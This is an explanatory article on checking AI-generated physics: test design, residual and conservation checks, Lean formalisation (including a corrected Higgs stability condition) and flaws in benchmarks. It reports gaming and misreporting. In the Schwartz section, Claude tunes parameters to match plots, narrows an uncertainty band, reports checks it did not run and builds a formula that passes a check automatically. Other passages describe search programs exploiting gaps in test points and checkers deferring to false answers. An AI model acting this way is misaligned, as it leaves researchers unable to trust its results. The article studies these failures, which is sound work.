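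PhysVEC has the model divide its script into small functions, such as one that builds the lattice and one that defines the energy, then tests each function separately and in combination. Separate tests help because small error rates compound. If each of ten functions has a 90% chance of working, and the errors are independent, the whole script has only a 35% chance. An ordinary repair loop usually reveals one error at a time, while separate tests can reveal all the faulty functions at once. With the ordinary loop, fewer than half the scripts generally ran, and access to software manuals rarely raised that above 75%. PhysVEC did better with all four models tested and came close to 100% for several combinations of model and topic.

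Scripts that ran still contained physical errors. In one task about electrons on two connected chains, one script had the wrong number of electrons and another had a Hamiltonian that was not Hermitian. The Hamiltonian is the matrix whose eigenvalues are the possible energies, and a Hermitian matrix equals its transpose with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. This property guarantees that the energies are real numbers. A program can test this structural invariant in one line, without using any of the energies.

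To check the physics, PhysVEC compares the script with a list of required settings. It then changes the script to produce cases with known answers, such as a system small enough to solve exactly, one with a symmetry that the output must share, or a setting for which a formula exists. Finally, it increases the numerical effort until the answer stops changing.

In a simulation of electrons in a trap, the list of settings showed that the AI model had given the trap the wrong depth and not rescaled the density. The corrected script passed six tests with known answers. PhysVEC then doubled the number of sweeps (rounds of improvement) from 40 to 80 and, based on the energy, classed the calculation as converged. Without PhysVEC, one script stopped too early and gave an off-centre, strongly oscillating density. Another made the trap much too deep, which squeezed all the electrons into a small region.

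Deng and colleagues tested the physics checks on only five tasks because of the computing time they need. With each model, PhysVEC completed more of these tasks than the ordinary loops did, but five tasks are too few to say how large the benefit is. People also wrote the lists of settings and the known answers. The ordinary loops had no such list, so part of PhysVEC's advantage may come from the extra information. A researcher with a new problem would have to write the list, and deciding on the right settings may be the hardest part of the work. A wrong answer can also pass the convergence test, because an iterative method can get stuck in the wrong state and stop changing.

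### Putting the output back into the equation

A checker can substitute a solver's output into the intended equation and compute the residual, regardless of who wrote the solver or how it works. For the faulty rod program, the residual $-u''+u-f$ on a fine grid is $(1+1/\pi^2)\sin\pi x$, which is far from zero.

A solver can converge even when the code contains the wrong equations, because convergence concerns only the equations as coded. Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of MOOSE files, each with one correct version and one containing a deliberate error, and all the simulations converged, with or without the error.

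Conservation checks have the same weakness if they use the program's own terms. The heater in the test problem supplies $2(\pi^2+1)/\pi=6.92$ units of heat per second. In the faulty program's solution, 6.92 units flow out through the ends, so the amounts seem to balance. But a rod at those temperatures would also lose 0.70 units to the air, and the intended equation requires the two losses together to equal the supply. The check therefore has to include every flow in the intended equation, even any that the code omits.

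Physical laws can also reveal errors in runs that finish normally. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) includes a stage called the Skeptic, which checks whether simulations of material structure obey the laws they should. Of 25 benchmark runs, 15 passed. Some of the rejected runs had finished with plausible numbers but violated parabolic scaling, the rule that a typical length grows as the square root of time.

### An oscillator that conserves energy and is still wrong

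A conserved quantity can be exactly right while the motion is wrong. Take a mass on a spring, with units chosen so that its position $x$ and velocity $v$ satisfy

$$x'=v,\qquad v'=-x$$

If the mass starts at $x=1$ with no velocity, the solution is $x=\cos t$ and $v=-\sin t$. The energy, $(x^2+v^2)/2$, stays at 1/2.

Suppose an AI system returns $x=\cos(1.01t)$ and $v=-\sin(1.01t)$. Because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the energy is exactly 1/2 at every moment, as it would also be if the mass never moved from $x=1$. But the motion is 1% too fast, so after 50 periods it is half a cycle ahead and the mass is at $-1$ when it should be at $+1$.

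Substituting the two wrong answers into the equations reveals both errors. For the fast oscillation, $x'-v=-0.01\sin(1.01t)$ and $v'+x=-0.01\cos(1.01t)$, so the residual vector always has length 0.01. For the motionless mass, $v'+x=1$. The checker must also test the starting point, because a mass at rest at $x=0$ satisfies both equations but has different initial conditions.

Errors like the fast oscillation occur in practice. Leapfrog, a standard method for simulating planets and molecules, gives a frequency of 1.0107 on this problem when the time step is 0.5, or about 13 steps per period. The energy varies by up to 6% but never drifts, while the position is half a cycle ahead after about 47 periods. Halving the step reduces the frequency error to 0.0026, so a refinement test would reveal the problem.

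### Conservation and step checks on language models

Rushdi, in *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, compared these two kinds of check on six language models asked to produce numerical solutions of equations of motion. Neither check needs the true solution. One measures how far a conserved quantity drifts, and the other, called step consistency, tests whether each short piece of the trajectory follows the equation.

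The conservation check caught trajectories that went badly wrong, but it missed timing errors, and a trivial answer could pass it. The step check also detected timing errors and trivial answers. For each model, Rushdi compared the ranking of trajectories by the step check with their ranking by true error. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.99 across the six models. When Rushdi left out one task at a time, they stayed between 0.81 and 0.90.

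The step check is therefore good for identifying which of a model's answers to distrust most. This is useful because some models' errors varied by a factor of more than 1,000 when they received the same prompt repeatedly. However, a high rank correlation does not establish what score is good enough. For example, if the fast oscillator's output has points 0.1 apart in time, each step ends only 0.001 from where it should. A tolerance of 0.01 per step would accept this, but 50 periods contain about 3,142 steps, and the errors all go the same way and add up to half a cycle.

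When Rushdi's prompts told the models to preserve the conserved quantity, some learned to produce trajectories that preserved it but moved incorrectly. This is easy to do for the spring, because a model can choose any curve for $x$ that stays between $-1$ and 1, set $v=\sqrt{1-x^2}$, and get exactly the right energy throughout. A conservation check then gives almost no evidence that a trajectory is correct, although it would have been useful if the models had not been told to preserve the quantity.

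The step check leaves much less room for this. These equations have only one solution from a given starting point, so a trajectory that satisfies them exactly must be the right one. But the checker needs a more accurate method than the one that produced the trajectory. Leapfrog output with a step of 0.5 satisfies leapfrog's own formula exactly, so a checker who used that formula with the same step would find no error.

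In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum swinging widely, tiny differences grow exponentially, so even a very small residual doesn't guarantee accurate positions. Two correct programs that round slightly differently will eventually produce different positions. For long simulations of such systems, checking the residual over short intervals and comparing averages, such as the average share of energy in each arm, makes more sense than requiring the results to match at a particular moment.

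## Using formal proof, and what it does not guarantee

The recurrence for the spin ring proves a formula for rings of every size, which no number of test runs could do. But someone has to check the proof, and people miss errors, especially in long arguments. A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Much of the recent work on formal proof in physics uses one called Lean.

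### Kinetic energy in Lean

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, explain the process with a very small example, the fact that the kinetic energy of a slow particle, $\tfrac12mv^2$, is never negative. The code begins by defining a particle:

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers, so a particle here has a mass and a velocity along a line. The last line assumes that the mass is positive, so anyone who describes a particular particle must prove that its mass is positive. The code then defines the kinetic energy of a particle `p` as `1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2`, and the theorem states that `0 ≤ kineticEnergy p` for every `p`.

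The proof consists of three commands. The first replaces the name `kineticEnergy` with its formula, the second brings in the assumption about the mass, and the third runs `positivity`, a small program that looks for a proof that an expression is not negative. Lean turns these commands into a fully detailed proof, which a part of Lean called the kernel checks. The kernel is a few thousand lines of code (Douglas 2026, *Axioms for physical reasoning*).

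As with a Wilf–Zeilberger certificate, how a proof was found does not matter. An AI system can make thousands of attempts, and the kernel will reject the invalid ones. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore consider an AI-written proof essentially trustworthy if it has no gaps and proves the right statement. Lean's `sorry` command accepts a statement without proof, and authors can also declare their own axioms. The command `#print axioms` reveals both.

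The kernel may contain errors. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could let Lean accept a false statement. Running the proof through a separately written checker reduces this risk.

Even a perfect kernel shows only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions. Krippendorf and colleagues stress that people must still judge whether the statement expresses what the physicist meant and whether its assumptions fit the system under study.

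Suppose someone leaves out the factor of 1/2 in the definition of kinetic energy. Lean still accepts the same proof that kinetic energy is never negative, because that is true with or without the factor. Catching the error requires another theorem about the same definition, such as one stating that the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to velocity is the momentum, $mv$. The faulty definition gives $2mv$, so nobody could prove that theorem. Many physics projects accept a new definition only once its author has proved several such properties.

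Contradictory assumptions are worse. If the definition also required the mass to be less than zero, no particle could satisfy it. Any claim about all particles would then have no counterexample, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Constructing one particle that meets every condition shows that the conditions don't contradict each other.

The assumptions may also be consistent but wrong for the system. For example, a theorem about $\tfrac12mv^2$ remains true at 80% of the speed of light, but at that speed $\tfrac12mv^2$ is less than half of the kinetic energy that relativity gives.

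### Whether the code matches the paper

A mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning is much harder to spot in research than in four lines about a particle. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Xena estimates, in a passage of the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mathstodon, that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who hears that a paper was "checked in Lean" would probably assume it did.

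Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can change the meaning of an argument while translating it into code that Lean accepts. They argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch would not show that the theorem is false, and Lean has still confirmed the theorem if the formal statement is the intended one. But the written argument, which mathematicians will read and reuse, would remain unchecked.

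Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Like Richardson's theorem about expressions that equal zero, this limit applies to programs that must handle every possible case, so it doesn't prevent a person from checking a particular statement.

A reader checking a formally proved result can skip the proof but has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. In September 2026 Anthropic released a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem's statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement about a quantum field, however, may depend on a long chain of definitions, any of which could be wrong.

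### A stability condition that fails at the boundary

The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particles. At each point in space, the two fields have values $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, each a pair of complex numbers. The potential $V$ gives the energy for every choice of $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$. Physicists call the potential stable if it never falls below some fixed number. Without this lower bound, the fields could release energy without limit and the theory would have no lowest-energy state.

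*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports an error in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006), whose condition for stability had become a standard reference. Tooby-Smith had set out to add the condition to Physlib, a shared library of physics in Lean, and chose the 2006 paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalise.

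The condition looks at one direction at a time. Let $R$ be the overall size of the fields, $|\Phi_1|^2+|\Phi_2|^2$, and let the direction be everything that stays the same when both fields grow by the same factor. Along a fixed direction, the potential is

$$V = AR + BR^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend only on the direction. The 2006 condition is that in every direction, either $B$ is positive, or $B$ is zero and $A$ is not negative. This guarantees a lowest value in each direction, which is $-A^2/4B$ when $A$ is negative and $B$ positive. But stability requires one floor for all directions together, and there are infinitely many directions.

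Tooby-Smith's counterexample is

$$V = 2\,\mathrm{Im}(\Phi_1^\dagger\Phi_2)+|\Phi_1-\Phi_2|^4$$

It meets the 2006 condition. The second term is zero only when the two fields are equal, and then the first term is zero as well.

To see that it has no floor, let each field have only one nonzero component, which makes $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ two points in a plane. Put both at a distance $r$ from the origin, separated by an angle $\varphi$, with $\Phi_2$ on the side that makes the first term negative. That term is then $-2r^2\sin\varphi$, and the other is the fourth power of the distance between the points. If we fix the angle and increase $r$, the fourth power eventually wins and $V$ rises. But if we keep the points exactly 1 apart while moving both outwards, the fourth power stays at 1 and

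$$V = 1-\sqrt{4r^2-1}$$

This is about −19 at $r=10$ and about −1,999 at $r=1000$, and it keeps falling as $r$ grows. The angle shrinks as $r$ grows, so the path never follows a single direction.

In Lean, Tooby-Smith had to define stability as the existence of a number $c$ such that $V \ge c$ for every choice of fields. The 2006 condition lets $c$ vary with the direction. In prose it is easy to assume that this condition implies stability, but Lean requires a proof, and none exists. Tooby-Smith instead proved in Lean that his potential satisfies the 2006 condition and is unstable.

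He also proved a correct replacement. The potential is stable exactly when there is a single number $c \ge 0$ such that, in every direction, $B \ge 0$ and, if $A$ is negative, $A^2 \le 4cB$. This condition is harder to use because it requires finding $c$. Whether a simpler condition exists is an open question.

### Why sampling could miss the error

Suppose someone looks for the minimum by trying angles one degree apart and every value of $r$. The lowest value at angle $\varphi$ is $-\tfrac14\cot^2(\varphi/2)$, so the search returns a finite minimum of about −3,283. Only a finer search suggests that something is wrong, because at intervals of a tenth of a degree the minimum drops to about −328,000.

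Random choices of the model's parameters would be even less likely to reveal the error. In the counterexample, the coupling $\lambda_1$, which multiplies $|\Phi_1|^4/2$, is exactly 2. At 2.001, $B$ is positive in every direction and the potential is stable; at 1.999, $B$ is negative in some direction and the potential is unstable. The 2006 condition gives the correct result in both cases. It can fail only when the minimum of $B$ is exactly zero and $A$ is also zero in a direction where $B$ reaches that minimum. Randomly drawn parameters have essentially no chance of meeting both requirements.

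This error occurs only at special values, so generic test points miss it. Symmetries can force a model to have such values. In the minimal supersymmetric model, one of the examples in the 2006 paper, $B$ is zero in some directions.

### What happened to the 2006 result

Tooby-Smith told the original authors about the error, and they agreed with him and planned a correction, according to Фокус's *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки*. The journal published the *Correction* (2026) in July.

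Tooby-Smith doesn't expect much damage to later work, because many physicists consider only the fourth-power terms. Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026) take this approach for a model with three Higgs fields in *Assessing boundedness from below*. They cite his finding, call the case where those terms vanish "tricky", and avoid it by requiring $B$ to be positive everywhere. However, *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model* (2015) extends the marginal case to any number of fields. The counterexample still applies there, because setting the extra fields to zero leaves the same path along which the potential decreases.

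As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalisation has found in a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise, so he worries that the physics literature contains many more errors. A handful of attempts is too few to estimate how common such errors are. This one may have lasted twenty years because so little depended on the marginal case. If so, errors would be rarer in results that people use more heavily.

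### Proving what follows from unproven physics

The Higgs potential is an explicit polynomial, so Tooby-Smith had a precise starting point, but many accepted results in physics have no rigorous starting point. Douglas formalised one of the best known of these, the solution that Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found in 1994 for a theory related to that of gluons but with an additional symmetry, supersymmetry, that makes it easier to analyse.

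At low energies the theory resembles electromagnetism, except that particles can carry magnetic as well as electric charge. A complex number $u$ labels its possible vacuum states. In each of them, two further complex numbers, $a$ and $a_D$, give the mass of an important class of charged particles as $|n_ea+n_ma_D|$, where $n_e$ and $n_m$ are the electric and magnetic charges. Seiberg and Witten obtained $a$ and $a_D$ from the curve

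$$y^2=(x^2-u)^2-\Lambda^4$$

where $\Lambda$ is an energy scale. With complex $x$ and $y$, the curve has the shape of a torus, and $a$ and $a_D$ are integrals along loops on it. At $u=\Lambda^2$ and $u=-\Lambda^2$, two roots of the right-hand side coincide, one of the loops shrinks to a point and a charged particle becomes massless.

Nobody can prove that this describes the theory, because nobody has given the full theory a rigorous definition. Douglas instead wrote down the physical assumptions as eight postulates:

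| Postulate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| H0 | At low energy, $a$, $a_D$, a coupling $\tau$ and the charges describe the theory |
| H1 | $a_D$ and $\tau$ are the first and second derivatives of one function of $a$, and the imaginary part of $\tau$ is positive |
| H2 | The description breaks down only where a charged particle becomes massless |
| H3 | Taking $u$ once round such a point changes $a$ and $a_D$ in a way that depends on the particle's charge |
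| H4 | Descriptions that differ in which charges they call electric are equivalent |
| H5 | A discrete symmetry acts on the vacuum states and permutes the points where the description breaks down |
| H6 | At weak coupling, the function in H1 is a known leading part plus corrections in powers of $\Lambda^4$ |
| H7 | Rescaling $\Lambda$ and $a$ together rescales the theory, and rotating $\Lambda$ without changing $\Lambda^4$ is a symmetry |

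The postulates appear as conditions in the theorems that use them, not as Lean axioms, so each theorem states what follows if they hold. Krippendorf and colleagues also recommend this, since incompatible axioms could make false statements provable. Douglas uses axioms only for established mathematics that he has not yet formalised.

From the postulates and this mathematics, he proved that a solution exists and is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric. He also proved that $u\,d\tau/du$ approaches $i/\pi$ when $u$ is large, which gives the rate at which the coupling changes with energy. The proofs are complete only for the simplest version of the theory. For the more general versions, they still rely on a single large axiom in place of much of the mathematics.

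### Testing the postulates by independent agreement

None of these proofs tests whether the postulates are true. To check them, Douglas turned to outside reviewers and an independent numerical calculation. He also points to an earlier confirmation by Nikita Nekrasov, who calculated the corrections in H6 directly. These corrections come from instantons, which are brief fluctuations of the fields.

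A short calculation shows what such agreement can test. For large $u$, the integral for $a$ gives

$$u=a^2+\frac{\Lambda^4}{8a^2}+\frac{5\Lambda^8}{512a^6}+\dots$$

Physicists can always make the first correction agree with another calculation by choosing how to normalise $\Lambda$. That leaves nothing to adjust in the second correction, whose coefficient must be 5/8 of the square of the first coefficient, since $5/512=\tfrac58\times\tfrac1{64}$. Counting instantons gives the same 5/8 without using the curve.

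Mathematicians have since proved that Nekrasov's calculation reproduces the Seiberg–Witten solution. But the calculation describes the physical theory only if the instanton series is exact, and H6 involves a closely related assumption. The agreement between the two is therefore good evidence for H2, which the instanton calculation doesn't use, and much weaker evidence for H6.

Douglas thinks this approach suits AI-generated physics because AI systems typically err by presenting an unjustified assumption as derived. In Lean, they would have to put the assumption in the theorem's conditions, an axiom or a definition, where a physicist can look for it. An assumption is easiest to overlook in a definition, so Douglas keeps the physical definitions in a separate dictionary, which links terms such as "coupling" to mathematical objects.

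### What formalisation costs

Anyone who formalises a result in a new area usually has to build its definitions first. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors on 24 September 2026, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. The physics library, Physlib, is much smaller and includes basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says physics would ideally need a million lines of code.

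A step that takes one line on paper can take a person a day in Lean. AI has made writing these proofs much faster, but it is less reliable at choosing definitions. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that a model may define a narrower version of a concept or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. It may also give an impressive name to a theorem that is true by definition. For example, a model could define the work done on a particle as the change in its kinetic energy and then prove in one line that the two are equal. In the real theorem, work is defined as force times distance, and the proof needs Newton's second law.

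These warnings carry some weight because two of the three researchers have a stake in formalisation. Sarra works for a company that develops AI tools for it, and Tooby-Smith started Physlib. They also report that once the code compiles, people tend to stop asking whether definitions and theorems mean what they should.

An approximation must be stated precisely before it can be proved. For example, "$\sin x\approx x$" can be replaced with the provable inequality $|\sin x-x|\le|x|^3/6$. The truncated formula for the spin ring can likewise become a correct theorem if the statement includes a bound on its error.

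For many approximations in physics, nobody has proved such a bound. In *Bridging Scales*, Xu Yang (2026) considers derivations that expand an equation in powers of a small quantity. One goes from an equation for light that scatters many times to a simpler equation for how the light diffuses. Many such derivations share the same steps, so Yang suggests formalising those steps once and reusing them, though he has not tried this. Computer algebra can already collect the terms of each order, but someone must still prove that the neglected terms stay small, which physicists often assume.

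Tooby-Smith would like formal verification to become the gold standard for physics papers. Requiring it everywhere would be premature while the libraries cover so little physics. It is already worth the effort for exact claims that other researchers will reuse and that sampling can't settle, such as a stability condition. For a single number or a fit to data, a direct numerical check usually takes much less work. Physicists could also write down the formal statement and its assumptions without attempting the proof. In the Higgs case, that alone would have made clear that the potential needs a single lower bound that holds in all directions.

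## Keeping the checks independent of the system being checked

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Most other checks are less reliable when the AI system that produced the result also writes the test, sees the test points or is rewarded for passing.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the mistakes in a formula. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given mistake 1% of the time, but if they miss the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10% and the second check adds nothing. The muon calculation went wrong this way when one group typed the same sign error into both of its programs.

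### Tests the AI can see

A wrong formula can match any known set of test points exactly. Suppose someone always tests the ring of six spins at $K=0.1$, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Take the correct partition function and add

$$1000\,(K-0.1)(K-0.2)(K-0.3)(K-0.4)(K-0.5)$$

The extra term is zero at all five points, so checking them would not expose it even with a tolerance of zero. At $K=1$ the formula is 15% too large. A single new point at $K=0.15$ would also expose the error, which is about 0.05% there, far above a tolerance of one in a million.

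A search that keeps whatever scores best can produce a program with the expected values stored in it. In AlphaEvolve's case, a scoring program tested whether a quantity was positive at a finite set of points, and the searches exploited the gaps between them. Testing more points shrinks the gaps, while exact algebra can remove them. For example, $(x-0.35)^2-0.0001$ is positive at every multiple of 0.1, but algebra shows that its minimum is $-0.0001$.

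The usual remedy is to withhold some test points. A program can draw them at random after the AI has submitted its final answer. The points lose their value with reuse, because an AI that learns whether it passed and can try again is also using them to search for an answer. Each set should therefore be used for only one final test, and a corrected result needs a new set.

Choosing the tolerance after seeing the discrepancy has a similar effect. A comparison often involves other choices, such as the range of the data and which runs to leave out. Suppose these choices allow ten reasonable versions of a test, and a wrong formula has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the versions were independent, the formula would pass at least one 65% of the time. Versions of the same test usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

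### A calculation adjusted to match

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation. He explains in *Vibe physics* that he used only text prompts, edited no files and pasted in none of his own calculations. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray, and physicists have measured its distribution very precisely. Near $C=3/4$, the standard approximation predicts a spike that does not exist. Resummation corrects this by adding up the largest terms from every order of the approximation. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) uses this method to derive a smooth distribution.

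After three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with plausible equations and plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely and questioned a term containing $\ln 3$, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for an uncertainty band for the prediction. Claude left out a standard source of uncertainty because including it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. Anyone comparing the prediction with data would use this band as the tolerance, so Claude had in effect set the tolerance for checking its own result.

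The most serious mistake was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into separate parts for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on the formula. Schwartz did not notice the mistake at first, and it took him hours to confirm. Claude corrected the formula after he pointed out which part was wrong and told it to derive that part from first principles.

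Claude also reported checks that it had not carried out. When Schwartz asked it to verify that the formulas reduced to known results, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, the full formula was supposed to reduce to a simpler one when a certain factor equals 1. Claude had written the full formula as the simpler one multiplied by that factor, so the formula passed the check automatically even though the physics was wrong.

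The field's standard cross-checks worked much better. One tests whether the prediction depends on arbitrary energy scales, which it should not, and another compares the formula with simpler calculations in limits where they should agree. Each revealed errors in the equations or the code. Claude could do such a check in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it, but did not know which checks to do. Much of the independence in this project came from a person choosing the tests, even though Claude ran them.

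This is one physicist's account of one project, published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Schwartz does not say how many errors each check caught, and newer models may behave differently. He reports that the correct final plot looks similar to the earlier false one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

### Asking another model to check

Schwartz also asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but found a few cases where all of them missed the same terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray $\log(4\pi)$ in the result.

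In his post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the physicist Steve Hsu describes a method in which one model instance generates each research step and a separate instance verifies it, with a person overseeing both. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max for a paper in *Physics Letters B* and says that its main idea came from GPT-5. He claims that this method sharply reduces error rates, but he gives no measured rate in the post. He also warns that the models are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he cautions that even experts can miss their mistakes.

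The paper concerns proposed changes to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system evolves, does not depend on the system's current state. Theories in which it does are called nonlinear, and they may conflict with relativity. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, so a calculation must give the same result whichever of two distant regions it updates first. GPT-5 proposed using this requirement to identify nonlinear theories that violate relativity.

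Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the proposed criterion tests a different property. He compared its verdicts on linear and nonlinear theories:

| How the Hamiltonian is built | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| From quantities at single points | accepted | accepted |
| From products of quantities at separate points | rejected | rejected |

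The two columns are the same, so the criterion depends on whether the theory is local, not on whether it is nonlinear. It also accepts a nonlinear theory that conflicts with relativity, for a reason Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski published in 1990 and 1991.

Their argument uses entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob share two spins that always give opposite results, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$. Here $Z$ is $+1$ for spin up and $-1$ for spin down, and $\langle Z\rangle$ is its average in the current state. At first the average is zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's spin is down and $\langle Z\rangle$ becomes $-1$. The term appears immediately, however far apart the two spins are. GPT-5's criterion includes neither entanglement nor measurement, so it can't detect this instantaneous effect.

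According to Oppenheim, Hsu recognises in the paper that the criterion is insufficient and argues that the conflict with relativity appears at later times, an argument Oppenheim considers unwarranted. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri calls the question behind Hsu's paper a valid unsolved problem, because nobody had shown in print that one recent nonlinear theory violates causality. The page for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, links to a discussion among the three physicists.

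Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper, and none found the error without a hint. After he pointed it out, GPT-5.1 agreed enthusiastically. That agreement is weak evidence because models tend to agree with the person asking. The comparison of linear and nonlinear theories is stronger evidence because anyone can repeat it without trusting a model.

### What a checker does with the answer

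A model that reviews a solution may rely on the reference answer instead of checking the argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this with 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions. Three models wrote the solutions. Eight models, including one of those three, then judged whether each solution contained an error. There were 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong answer and 24 that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

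When the checkers also saw an answer described as known to be correct, their average accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. This measure weights flagging flawed solutions and passing sound ones equally, so guessing would score 50%. The improvement in detecting flawed solutions came from those with wrong answers, of which the checkers flagged 30 percentage points more. Detection of faulty reasoning that led to a right answer fell by 8 points, but the margin of error includes no change.

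The researchers then gave seven of the checkers false answers presented as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, flagging fell by 66 points, to well below the rate with no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker claimed to have found an error in an intermediate step, although there wasn't one.

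The result for right answers with faulty reasoning comes from only 24 solutions, and people and models disagreed about many of the labels. The effect of false answers was much larger and went in the same direction for all seven checkers. It is therefore safer to have a model judge the derivation before it sees the expected answer, then compare the answers separately. The experiment does not show that this method will find most reasoning errors.

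### Right answers marked wrong

The false answers in that experiment were deliberate, but ordinary answer keys also contain mistakes. Before the experiment, Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI systems. They found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such problems in six benchmarks. On four of them they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions, of which the automatic graders rejected 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers:

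| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Flawed question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, experts reviewed only the rejected answers. In the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts examined every question they covered and found 51 flawed questions and seven mistakes by the model.

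Many of the graders' mistakes were very simple. For the tension in a rope, the model's answer was $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the answer key had $\sqrt6P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by $\sqrt6$ gives the second, but PHYBench's grader compares the form of the expressions and gave the model no credit. Using a computer algebra system to check that the difference simplifies to zero would have avoided this.

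A consistency check can also reveal an error in an answer key. In one HLE question, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A moving observer sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle the moving observer sees between stars $i$ and $j$. The answer key gave $-\sqrt2$, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio cannot be negative.

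The correct value follows from Lorentz invariance. For two light rays with frequencies $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$, all observers agree on $\omega_i\omega_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$. The frequencies cancel in

$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})}$$

so all observers agree on this number as well. The first observer sees equal angles and gets 1. For the second, $1-\cos\theta_{12}=1$ and $1-\cos\theta_{23}=1+1/\sqrt2$, so the requested ratio is $1/(1+1/\sqrt2)=2-\sqrt2$. This was the model's answer.

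Other questions had no unique answer. One CritPt problem required the energy of a system of spins but did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and these conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The 12 mistakes out of 250 are weak evidence that the model rarely gets physics wrong. The reviewers classified a case as a benchmark error whenever the question was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, they saw a question only after the model had failed up to five times, so they rarely saw questions that it sometimes gets right. On the 116 HLE questions that remained after the audit, about 21% of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts were still marked wrong.

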